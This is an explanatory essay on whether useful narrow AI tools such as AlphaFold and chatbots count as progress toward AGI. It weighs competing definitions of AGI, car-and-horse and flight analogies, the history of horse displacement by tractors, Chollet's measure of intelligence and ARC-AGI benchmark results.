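# Does the Usefulness of Narrow AI Tools Count as Progress Toward AGI?

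## What does it mean to call a useful AI tool progress toward AGI?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a possible future AI system that equals or surpasses people at all, or almost all, cognitive tasks. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition. Most AI that people have put to practical use does something far more limited, such as playing chess, sorting mail or steering a car, though some of it is very valuable. Since 2022 a newer kind of system, the chatbot that writes, translates and programs on request, has spread faster than the personal computer did. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, reports that at least 700 million people use the leading systems each week.

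People disagree about whether a useful AI tool counts as progress toward AGI. Some hold that practical value and general intelligence are independent, so a tool can have one without the other. Others hold that economic impact is the test that matters, and that a system able to do most of the world's paid work would be AGI regardless of what happened inside it. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people use words such as "narrow", "general", "useful" and "progress" in different senses.

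### Narrow AI and general-purpose models

Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could only play chess. "Narrow" refers to the system's breadth, not its quality. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper on comparing minds and machines, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 described narrow AI as performing "a useful and specific function" at human level or better. Narrow AI was therefore already described as useful well before the present argument about AGI.

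*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) treats a system as narrow if people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure it to perform well again after a small change in context or specification. This test does not depend on how difficult the system's task is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow systems, although driving in traffic is not simple.

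A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many tasks without rebuilding it. The familiar example is the large language model, which developers train on enormous quantities of text and which powers products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can summarise a contract, translate a letter or write a computer program, depending on what the user asks for, so "narrow" is a poor word for it.

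A general-purpose model is not necessarily AGI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 review, classes several existing models as general-purpose but treats AGI as a potential future system. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of the leading models as "jagged". At the start of 2026, the best of them could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in the middle of a long task.

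Some critics object even to the term "general-purpose". *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) dismisses it as misleading marketing, arguing that a language model will answer any prompt in any field, but judging the answer requires knowledge of that field. This is a fair complaint about reliability but a weaker one about breadth, since a system that attempts a wide range of tasks, and does some well and others badly, is still much broader than a chess computer.

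In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed Levels of AGI, a scheme that grades performance and generality separately. It classes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as "virtuoso" but narrow. It classed the chatbots of the time as general but only "emerging", meaning that they matched or slightly outperformed an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* explains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go further in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) by dividing generality itself into levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists the upper levels as success in several different task domains, success in most domains, and success in the full range of human cognitive tasks.

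Whether AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, counts as narrow AI depends heavily on where one draws the boundary. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, treat the 2021 AlphaFold as the archetype of a specialised system, whose makers designed its training and architecture for a single scientific problem. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless list its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI, because researchers can adapt models of this kind to neighbouring problems such as predicting how proteins interact. Both classifications are defensible, since AlphaFold 3 has considerable range inside structural biology and none outside it, but the 2021 version is the clearer case of narrow AI.

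### Progress toward which AGI?

The term AGI caught on partly as a protest. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that researchers adopted it in the late 1990s and early 2000s because they felt projects such as Deep Blue had drawn their colleagues away from the original aim of building broadly capable machines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who had in mind systems usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001 for a book that required such systems to learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created, so early ideas of AGI included both practical use and the ability to learn.

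Later definitions have tended to pick one strand, and Goldfeder and colleagues sort them into three clusters.

- On a cognitive definition, AGI is AI that matches the abilities of an educated adult, a standard that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned into a scored set of tests.
- On a learning-based definition, AGI is AI that learns new skills as efficiently as people do, an idea that the computer scientist François Chollet set out in 2019 under the name of skill-acquisition efficiency.
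- On an economic definition, AGI is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is nearly the wording in the charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

The same system can meet one definition of AGI and fail another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested against five kinds of definition the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only where the definition counted performance on whatever tasks the claimant had chosen. It failed on the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues and on Chollet's measure, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without data on whether AI was replacing workers. Nobody has independently repeated this one author's scoring, and models have improved since. But whatever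 the exact scores, the same evidence can lead to different verdicts under different definitions.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a deeper objection to the word "progress", which suggests a single path from narrow AI through human-level intelligence to something beyond it. They argue that no such path exists. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they argue that any way of weighting those goals and environments to produce a single score is arbitrary. Two formulas that are about equally plausible may give the same system very different scores.

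Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, doubt that people are a good standard for general intelligence either. They argue that humans are good at what evolution required of them, and that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player in history, plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that real brains never have enough of any of these.

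Claims of progress toward AGI can still be meaningful, but whoever makes them has to name the definition and the tasks they are using. Burnell and colleagues propose one way to do this. They would test a system on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compare each result with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. This produces a profile instead of a single score, and a system may improve on some faculties while staying flat on others. Making a protein predictor more accurate would presumably change almost none of its profile.

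### Four questions in one phrase

Usefulness is the practical value of a system to those who use it, whether or not they pay for it. It is easy to confuse with capability, which is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Burnell and colleagues describe two systems that can both fix a bug in a program, one in a minute and the other in six hours. Both have the capability, but the faster one is much more useful. Usefulness also differs from economic impact, which is the measurable effect of AI on revenue, productivity, employment or growth. A free tool can be very useful to a scientist but have little measurable effect on any of these.

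The claim that usefulness matters when we talk about AGI could mean any of four things: that usefulness is part of what AGI is, that it is evidence AGI is near, that it makes AGI arrive sooner, or that it matters more than AGI does. A common argument fails to separate these claims. It holds that AlphaFold has greatly helped biology, so AI is advancing, so AGI must be closer. AlphaFold is a good case for separating them because its usefulness is hardly in doubt. A protein's shape largely determines what the protein does, finding that shape by experiment can be slow and expensive, and AlphaFold set a new standard of accuracy in predicting it.

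Whether usefulness is part of AGI depends on the type of definition. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they do not offer their score as a direct predictor of automation. Learning-based definitions are about how efficiently a system acquires a skill, regardless of what the skill is worth. Under either approach, AlphaFold's value to biologists has no bearing on whether it is AGI. Value does count under an economic definition, but AlphaFold still falls far short because it does one task in one science, not most paid work. Goldfeder and colleagues take a mixed position. They would replace AGI with the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they measure by speed of learning. Among tasks that people can't do, they count only those with utility, a term they do not define.

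Something can be evidence of AGI without being part of it, as a falling barometer is evidence of a storm. The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. If AlphaFold's success was about as probable whether AGI is near or far off, it is little evidence either way, however valuable it may be.

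Goldfeder and colleagues' account of AlphaFold's success suggests that the two probabilities are roughly equal, because concentrating on one problem required no general ability in the system. They may not be quite equal, since AlphaFold uses deep learning, the broad method also behind language models, and success on a hard scientific problem is slight evidence in favour of that method. Usefulness across many unrelated jobs that nobody had prepared the system for would be stronger evidence, which is one reason why a language model's usefulness may deserve to be interpreted differently from AlphaFold's.

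A tool might also bring AGI forward without resembling it. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology who worked in AI research when the term AGI was gaining ground, told Scientific American that many supposedly narrow goals, such as teaching a computer to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence. AlphaFold seems to contribute little directly, since knowing a protein's shape doesn't help anyone design a language model. Its success could contribute indirectly, because a celebrated result can bring money and talented staff to a company that is also pursuing AGI, though it can just as easily draw researchers away from general systems and into specialised science. A programming assistant could help more directly, because the people who develop AI models spend much of their time writing code. If a tool does speed up research on AGI, its existence is a reason to expect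 AGI earlier, even though nothing in the tool is general.

The remaining question, whether usefulness matters more than AGI does, is about priorities. Someone can answer yes and still think that we learn nothing about AGI from useful tools. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, comes close to a yes in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. He grants that language models are useful in many ways and does not think it matters whether they are generally intelligent. A biologist studying a protein could take the same view of AlphaFold. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give another reason not to fixate on generality. Generality does not transform a society by itself, because the technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and prompt complementary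 inventions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the other side in 2014, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote. He accepted that specialised systems would have many uses, but held that further, profound issues arise only with machines general enough to substitute for people at all kinds of tasks. Recht and Bostrom could agree on all the facts about AlphaFold, because Recht is asking what people can do with the tools they have, while Bostrom is asking what they should prepare for. AlphaFold can be of enormous value to medicine without changing Bostrom's concern.

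## What does the “cars are not horses” argument show?

A car does much of the work that people once kept horses for, but it is nothing like a horse. Some people who argue about AI conclude from this that a very useful machine may have nothing to do with AGI. Others draw the opposite lesson, that machines could take over human work without thinking as people do. The comparison has no standard source, but Orchard (2025) makes a similar one in the blog post *This engine has no horses*, writing that AI isn't thinking, just as the horsepower in a car isn't horses, but that it can still get you places.

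### Two arguments from one car

The no-step argument plays AI down:

1. A car is very useful, and it does much of the work that horses used to do.
2. However good cars become, building them brings nobody closer to building a horse.
3. So a machine can be very useful at a job without being a step toward whatever did the job before.
4. Useful AI stands to AGI as the car stands to the horse.
5. So useful AI need not be a step toward AGI.

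The displacement argument starts from the same car and ends with a warning:

1. Engines, in cars and tractors, displaced horses from nearly all their work.
2. These machines did not resemble horses in build or behaviour.
3. So a machine can displace a worker without resembling it.
4. AI stands to human workers as the engine stood to horses.
5. So AI can displace human work without human-like intelligence.

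Although the two arguments are opposite in tone, they are compatible. Someone could accept both and expect AI to take many jobs without ever becoming AGI. The arguments conflict only if AGI is defined economically. By that definition, enough job displacement would mean that AGI had arrived, and a tool that takes over a good share of paid work is plainly a step toward it.

Both arguments depend on the idea that a machine can do a job without resembling whatever did it before. Computer scientists were saying this long before language models existed. In a 1984 conference address, *The threats to computing science*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that the question of whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". A submarine crosses the ocean whether or not we call that swimming. But Dijkstra also mocked the dogma that machines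 can do whatever people do, only better and cheaper. His remark dismisses a question about words and leaves open how much human work machines will be able to do.

Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, developed the idea more fully using flight. They criticised the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge exchanging written messages with it can't tell it from a person. They compared AI researchers who tried to pass the test to early inventors who put beaks and flapping wings on their flying machines. Copying birds made sense while nobody knew which features mattered, but flight advanced quickly once builders stopped doing it. The Wright brothers worked on lift, stability, control and the ratio of power to weight one at a time, and used unbirdlike equipment such as box kites and launch catapults. Even the airfoil, the wing shape on which almost all birds depend,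 was discovered through experiments with artificial flyers, and people could recognise it in a gull's wing only afterwards. Whitby (1997), who had been using the flight analogy since the late 1980s, added in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* that nobody knows how to build a practical aircraft that flaps its wings, and that this doesn't really matter.

### Is AGI the horse or the journey?

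Hayes and Ford also made an early form of the no-step argument, but about passing the Turing test rather than building a horse. They pointed out that cameras, copiers and cars already contained AI techniques, and they saw no particular reason to think of these as parts of something that might pass the test. Combining them all would produce a machine far too good in some ways and far too bad in others to pass. This did not bother them, because they wanted useful tools and thought that a truly human-like program would be "nearly useless".

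That last judgement now looks wrong. Rapaport (2026) notes that some people now believe large language models have passed the Turing test. Hundreds of millions of people find it useful to have a machine they can talk to much as they would to a person. Language models also complicate the lesson from flight. Developers trained them to continue mostly human-written text, which is a kind of imitation, though of human output rather than the workings of the brain. So the lesson from flight still holds for mechanisms, but it is much less convincing for behaviour.

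The no-step argument depends mainly on its fourth premise, which compares AGI to the horse. If AGI means a mind that works as a human mind does, the premise is fair and the argument succeeds, because people could build useful tools forever without getting nearer to such a mind. But if AGI is defined by what it does, it is more like transport than like a horse, and the car was progress in transport.

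The cognitive, learning-based and economic definitions of AGI all describe what a system can do, and none requires human-like inner workings. The argument that narrow tools are no step toward AGI is therefore weaker under researchers' usual definitions than under the popular picture of AGI as an artificial person.

Defenders of the argument can offer a better version. A car is progress in transport but not in refrigeration, and similarly a tool may advance one function while AGI consists in another. AlphaFold's skill at predicting protein shapes differs from the ability to learn new skills quickly, and Chollet separates automation from intelligence in this way. I think this version is sound, but it doesn't depend on cars being unlike horses.

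The analogy also makes whether a given tool is a step toward AGI a question of fact rather than logic, since progress in one function sometimes helps another. A car can't fly, for example, but petrol engines powered both early cars and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. The conclusion of the no-step argument is only that useful AI *need not* be a step toward AGI. Showing that a particular tool *is not* a step requires examining that tool.

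### What the car left to the driver

The displacement argument has a different weakness. A worker usually does several things at once, and a machine may take over only some of them. Orchard gives the example of a rider who passes out. The horse still knows the way home, but a car would end up in a ditch. A horse also knows to avoid a cliff, while a car goes wherever the driver points it.

The engine took over the horse's pulling. Horsepower measures that pulling, but not the horse's sense of direction or its care for its own safety. Engines could replace horses because pulling could be separated from these other abilities, and because people were willing to make up for the missing abilities by steering more carefully and building better roads. Flight followed the same pattern. Hayes and Ford doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the ocean. Aeroplanes succeeded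 anyway because their passengers wanted neither ability and people built runways.

Farmers also reorganised their land. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture, Csorba (1959) found that the use of work animals persisted most in parts of the South where farmers grew small plots of cotton and tobacco. A farmer with so little land usually couldn't afford a tractor and its equipment. But small farms were merging into larger ones where machinery was profitable, so the conditions that favoured mules were disappearing.

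An online debate about AGI in October 2025 centered on the same issue of separability. One participant argued that AI systems are so fast, cheap and easy to connect to other software that they can automate much of the work even if they are worse than people at many things, just as a plane can fly without flapping its wings. His opponent replied that unfamiliar situations come up all the time, in driving a taxi as well as in science, so a system that can't learn from a few examples would fail at many whole jobs. In effect, they disagreed about whether employers could separate most of a job from the handling of novelty. The analogy with flight can't settle this, because the answer will differ from job to job. Translating a standard contract may be easy to separate from handling the unusual cases, but investigating a news story probably isn't.

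The displacement argument also leaves out a difference between horses and people. When engines took over pulling, people did the tasks that engines couldn't, so horses had no work left. When AI takes over part of a human job, people keep the tasks it can't do, though there may be fewer of these tasks and they may pay badly. To displace people as completely as engines displaced horses, AI would have to do those remaining tasks too, and a system with that much range would be AGI on an economic definition and perhaps on others. So the displacement argument may well be right about a large part of human work, but it doesn't show that machines could take over all of it without something very like general intelligence.

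In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared language models to forklifts. The athlete Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300 kg yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds, which is far beyond Barak, but he and a forklift together are stronger than she is. If we measure strength by what it lets us do, it belongs to the person and machine together. Barak suggested that language models can supply intelligence in the same way, adding to what a person can do without having goals of their own.

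In this analogy, people keep a role because a forklift needs a driver. But Barak added that the agent using the forklift could itself be an AI, which developers might make from the same language model by training it further or simply instructing it to act as an agent. Developers have since built many such systems. The comparison with ordinary machines starts to fail here, because nobody could turn a forklift into its own driver by giving it instructions.

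### What happened to the horses

The horse numbers that people quote are not always consistent. USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table from the 1959 census of agriculture, gives official counts going back to 1840. There was no farm census in 1915, when numbers probably peaked, but *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) reprints an estimate for that year.

| Year | Horses and mules in the United States | Source |
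|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million | USDA |
| 1900 | 21.6 million | USDA |
| 1915 | 26.5 million | Kilby |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | USDA |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | USDA |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | USDA |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | USDA |

Kilby's series ends with 3.1 million in 1960. Whether one starts from 1915 or from 1920, the fall to about 1960 is roughly 88%.

The census counted animals on farms, so most of the animals in these figures lost their work to tractors, not cars. Csorba explains that farmers switched because a tractor did more work in less time. A 1943 study in the South found that using a tractor instead of mules cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. Tractors also became more versatile as manufacturers introduced interchangeable equipment.

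The change was slow at first. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes the claim in a 1915 tractor sales booklet that "some horses will always have to be kept" for the light jobs. This looked about right for a generation. As late as 1940, most farms had horses or mules but no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor but no animals. Then horses lost the light jobs too. By 1956, Csorba reports, horses and mules planted only about 12% of the corn and cotton acreage, and most farms that still had working animals used them fewer than ten days a year. Many of the animals that left the farms were made into dog and cat food.

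The economist Wassily Leontief made the horse a standard example in arguments about automation. People usually date his comparison to 1983, but tim h, a writer on the forum LessWrong, traces it to 1966. Leontief (1979) used it in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* to show that productivity figures can mislead. If the harvest stays the same while tractors gradually replace horses, the harvest per tractor falls, making tractors look less productive, while the harvest per horse rises until the last horse leaves the farm. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that workers' jobs are safe.

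Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) reproduces a 1982 passage in which Leontief explained why he thought people might be replaced next. Earlier machines had replaced muscle, but computers were starting to take over "the functions of the human nervous system", in services as well as factories. A year later, in his best-known prediction, Leontief (1983) wrote in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* that the role of people as the most important factor of production would shrink, just as the role of horses in farming had shrunk until tractors replaced them all.

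Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, brought the comparison to a wider public. They added that the number of horses kept rising even after railways replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express, because there was more to carry over short distances. An observer in 1900 could have concluded from sixty years of evidence that machines create work for horses.

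Their figures need a small correction that doesn't affect their argument. They say the number of horses and mules grew sixfold from 1840 to 1900, to more than 21 million, and then fell by nearly 88% to three million in 1960. By the census counts, the number grew fivefold by 1900, and a fall from 21 million to three million is about 86%. Both of their figures fit better if the growth is measured to, and the fall from, the peak of about 1915 to 1920.

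This history strongly supports the claim that a machine can displace a worker without resembling it. Tractors did not reason, feel or find their way home, yet they took over nearly all of the horse's work on American farms within about forty years. The history also shows that a worker's remaining tasks can look secure for decades before machines take them over too. It shows that such displacement is possible, but a single case can't show how likely it is to happen again.

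### Will people follow?

In *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes the argument, which he describes as popular, that AI will do to workers what tractors did to horses. He adds that the major AI builders seem to agree with it but may not be a random sample of opinion.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee give several reasons why people differ from horses. They think the strongest is that people often want to deal with other people. Audiences want human actors and athletes, and patients want a therapist they can bond with. People can also own capital, vote for policies that protect their incomes, and revolt if their governments ignore them.

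Only some of these reasons count against Leontief's argument. The demand for human company suggests that some human work will survive, but ownership and votes suggest only that people could live well even if most of their work did not. Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept this. They thought it unlikely that machines would take over from human labour within ten years, and they were right, but they saw a real possibility that human labour would eventually become less relevant, as horse labour had.

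The horse figures can also mislead because they count animals, not jobs. Owners bred and fed horses for a purpose, so the number of horses fell when the work disappeared. Nobody sets the human population according to how many people the economy needs. The number of horses has recovered since the 1950s because people came to value them for recreation and company. Kilby cites an industry survey that found 9.2 million in 2003, though it included many animals that a farm census would miss. This recovery is a little like Brynjolfsson and McAfee's point about human company, but it is not very reassuring, since the horses had no say in it.

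In *The Race Between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo answer Leontief's argument about work by modeling an economy in which technology automates old tasks while also creating new ones. They argue that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. When the tractor arrived, a farmhand could learn to drive it or move to a factory, but a horse could not.

This is a good answer as long as the machine stays narrow. Tractors could pull a wider range of equipment each decade, but they never became able to keep accounts or do any of the jobs they had created. But people can apply a general-purpose model to a new task without rebuilding it. If the range of tasks these models can do keeps widening, they may be able to do new tasks almost as soon as those tasks appear, which would shrink the advantage that Acemoglu and Restrepo rely on. Cars only became better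 cars, so we can't use either version of the car analogy to predict whether this will happen.

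## Can AI do valuable work without general intelligence?

François Chollet (2019) separates usefulness from intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He criticizes other AI researchers for comparing machines with people at single tasks, such as board games, and treating a high score as a sign of intelligence. This makes sense for people, because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have a general ability to learn that would also help with many other tasks. A machine can become good at chess without that ability.

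Researchers had already learned from chess that a machine can do a difficult task well without general intelligence. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, perception, memory and several kinds of learning, and many people assumed that a machine would need all of these to play well. Deep Blue won by searching through possible moves instead. Chollet concluded that someone with general abilities can acquire a particular skill, but there is "no clear path from the specific to the general".

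### How developers buy skill

Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, which he equates with how efficiently a system acquires skills. Developers can increase a system's skill without changing its intelligence, either by building in their own knowledge of the task or by adding more training data.

Chollet's simplest example is a lookup table that stores millions of situations from a video game, each with the right move. For each new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its move. With unlimited data, this would be enough to master any video game, but the program can do almost nothing with a situation unlike those it has stored. Chollet thought the game-playing systems of the time were closer to this lookup table than their makers admitted. OpenAI trained a system called Five on 45,000 years of Dota 2 play, and it beat top human players.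 But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet also considers how much a task changes between training and use, which he calls generalisation difficulty. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are "true". If −0.1 then turns out to be "true", that rule fails, and the system needs more than the simplest rule that fits its training examples. A task has no generalisation difficulty if the simplest program that handles the training examples also handles every later case.

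In simplified form, his measure of intelligence is an average, over a chosen range of tasks, of:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet expresses the last three quantities as fractions of the length of the shortest computer program that could do the task well enough. Prior knowledge of 0.1 means the system starts with a tenth of the information it needs. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, not the number of examples. It can exceed 1 because a slow learner needs the same information repeatedly. Nobody can calculate these program lengths exactly, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for producing scores.

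Two hypothetical systems read invoices for a large company, each with 90% accuracy. One learned from ten examples and the other from ten million. The figures below are invented, and they omit the value of the task because it is the same for both systems.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 10 | 10 million |
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.05 |
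| Prior knowledge | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Result | 1.35 | 0.025 |

The fast learner comes out 54 times as intelligent at this task because it absorbed less information and faced a harder problem. Ten invoices leave much to work out, while ten million cover nearly every case that will arise. But a company that wants its invoices read would pay the same for either system if they cost the same to run.

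The two systems stop being equally valuable when the task changes. If the company's suppliers adopt a new type of invoice, the fast learner may need only ten more examples, while the slow one may need millions, which somebody has to collect and label. So market value is independent of intelligence only when customers are buying a finished skill, because customers who expect to need new skills have a reason to pay for intelligence.

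A system can be useful without being intelligent, though an intelligent system would almost certainly be useful too. Chollet would probably agree with the second point. In 2019 he expected that a system able to pass his test of intelligence would be practically valuable, although he called this prediction highly speculative.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, includes the objection that the everyday notion of intelligence is too broad to reduce to skill-acquisition efficiency, though efficient learning is clearly one manifestation of it. Chollet himself says that his is not the one true definition, but he doesn't need it to be, because the lookup table wouldn't count as generally intelligent under most other definitions either.

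### What is left for intelligence to do?

Chollet defended this view in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He described language models as enormous stores of memorised patterns and small programs. He said that making them larger increased their skill and usefulness but did not make them more intelligent.

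Patel asked Chollet to imagine that developers recorded the screens of all remote workers and trained a model to do their jobs. The workers would lose those jobs, and the model would generate trillions of dollars of economic activity. Patel asked whether this would still be memorisation, and Chollet accepted that it could be. He said memorisation can automate almost anything as long as the range of tasks doesn't change, but "automation is not the same as intelligence". In his view, a system needs intelligence when it has to deal with change, novelty and uncertainty.

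Chollet gave an evolutionary reason for thinking that the ability to learn matters. Many insects survive on behaviour fixed by their genes. If the human environment had been equally predictable, evolution could have given people a fixed program too, but people are born knowing little and able to learn a lot. Chollet said that a self-driving car, which lacks this ability, would fail in London if it had been trained in the San Francisco Bay Area, because people in London drive on the left.

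Patel asked Chollet "what good is intelligence?" if developers can use brute force on every task that supposedly requires it. He also objected that people say a child has learned algebra but that a model with the same skill has memorised it. Chollet granted that much of what children learn at school is memorisation and that adults constantly mix memory with reasoning, but he said that people, unlike the models, are not limited to memory.

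I think Patel's question is a strong one if we care mainly about economic effects. The main issue is then whether tasks change faster than developers can retrain their models. Tax rules change every year, but a company could retrain a tax program just as often, so the program might never need to handle a new rule by itself. A reporter working on a new story, however, can't wait for next year's model.

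Chollet's reply works better as an explanation of who supplies the intelligence in Patel's imaginary economy. Someone still has to notice that a task has changed, decide what the system should do instead and collect new examples. This could be a small or large part of the world's work, and we can't tell which from the definition of intelligence. But if people still do it, intelligence is still necessary, and the people who maintain the machines supply it.

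### Cleverness and services

The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar distinction in a Mastodon post in December 2025. He doubted that the AI tools of the time could achieve anything like genuine AGI, but thought "artificial general cleverness" was becoming real. By this he meant the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by fairly improvised means, such as brute-force computation or tricks from the training data. The results can be wrong, but such systems can still succeed at more and more tasks, especially when strict checking filters out their mistakes.

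Tao compared the effect to a magic trick, which is amazing until one learns how it was done. He wrote that cleverness and intelligence are somewhat correlated in people, but much less so in AI tools. This is close to Chollet's point about chess, except that Chollet was mostly thinking of skills that developers build one at a time, while the cleverness Tao describes is general. A system with enough of it might satisfy a cognitive or economic definition of AGI, even if Tao would not call the system intelligent. His distinction depends on how a system gets its answers, and he does not offer a way to measure it.

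Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a different route to generality in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He agreed that learning differs from competent performance and that AI developers routinely separate the two. But he thought narrow systems could together provide general capability, even if none of them was an AGI. He expected developers to build a growing collection of AI services, each for a limited task, including the tasks involved in developing AI.

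Chollet objects to adding up skills in this way. He told Patel that there are infinitely many possible skills, so no collection of them amounts to the ability to learn a new one. Drexler's model avoids the objection by including services that create other services, so the collection can develop a skill it lacks when someone asks for it.

Drexler's view is compatible with Chollet's framework. Chollet said in 2019 that the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the engineer who wrote it, and that one can count the engineer as part of the system. Drexler in effect automates the engineer's work and counts the whole collection of tools as one system. On this view, a narrow tool is progress toward general capability if it helps produce other tools, and AlphaFold hardly does this.

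### How language models did on the tests

Chollet created a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1, to try to measure what skill tests miss. Each puzzle shows an average of about three pairs of small coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One puzzle might require completing a symmetrical pattern, and another counting shapes. The puzzles use only basic ideas about objects, numbers, geometry and goals, so a large vocabulary or knowledge of history doesn't help. Chollet kept some puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

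When Chollet spoke to Patel, language models were still doing badly on the puzzles. The best approach, by Jack Cole, scored 35%, while average people scored about 85%. Cole had trained a small model on millions of generated puzzles, then briefly retrained it for each test puzzle. Chollet said that without the retraining, such a system scored only 1% or 2%.

Patel asked what it would mean if a model reached 80% within a year. Chollet doubted this would happen, but when Patel pressed him on whether it would put the world on track for AGI, he answered "quite possibly, yes". He added that he would want to see a model do it without training designed to anticipate the test.

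Six months later, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, so it did not quite meet Chollet's condition. But in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet called the result a surprising and important step. He said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier models in the GPT family could not, which made his June 2024 description of language models out of date.

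Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, still held that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, had "plateaued on true generalization". According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argued that the focus on ever larger models had blurred the line between memorised skill and general intelligence. He had earlier claimed that OpenAI set progress toward AGI back by five to ten years, as Afifi-Sabet (2026) recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

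ARC Prize, the foundation started by Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has since released two successors, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* groups ARC-AGI-2 with the original as a test of passive reasoning. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Scores depend on how many actions a system takes compared with people, which makes the test a fairly direct measure of experience in Chollet's sense.

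The first results were dismal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models scored below 0.5%. At about this time, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

Improvement was rapid, but part of it came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI retained GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public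 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that a standard harness allows fair comparisons between companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

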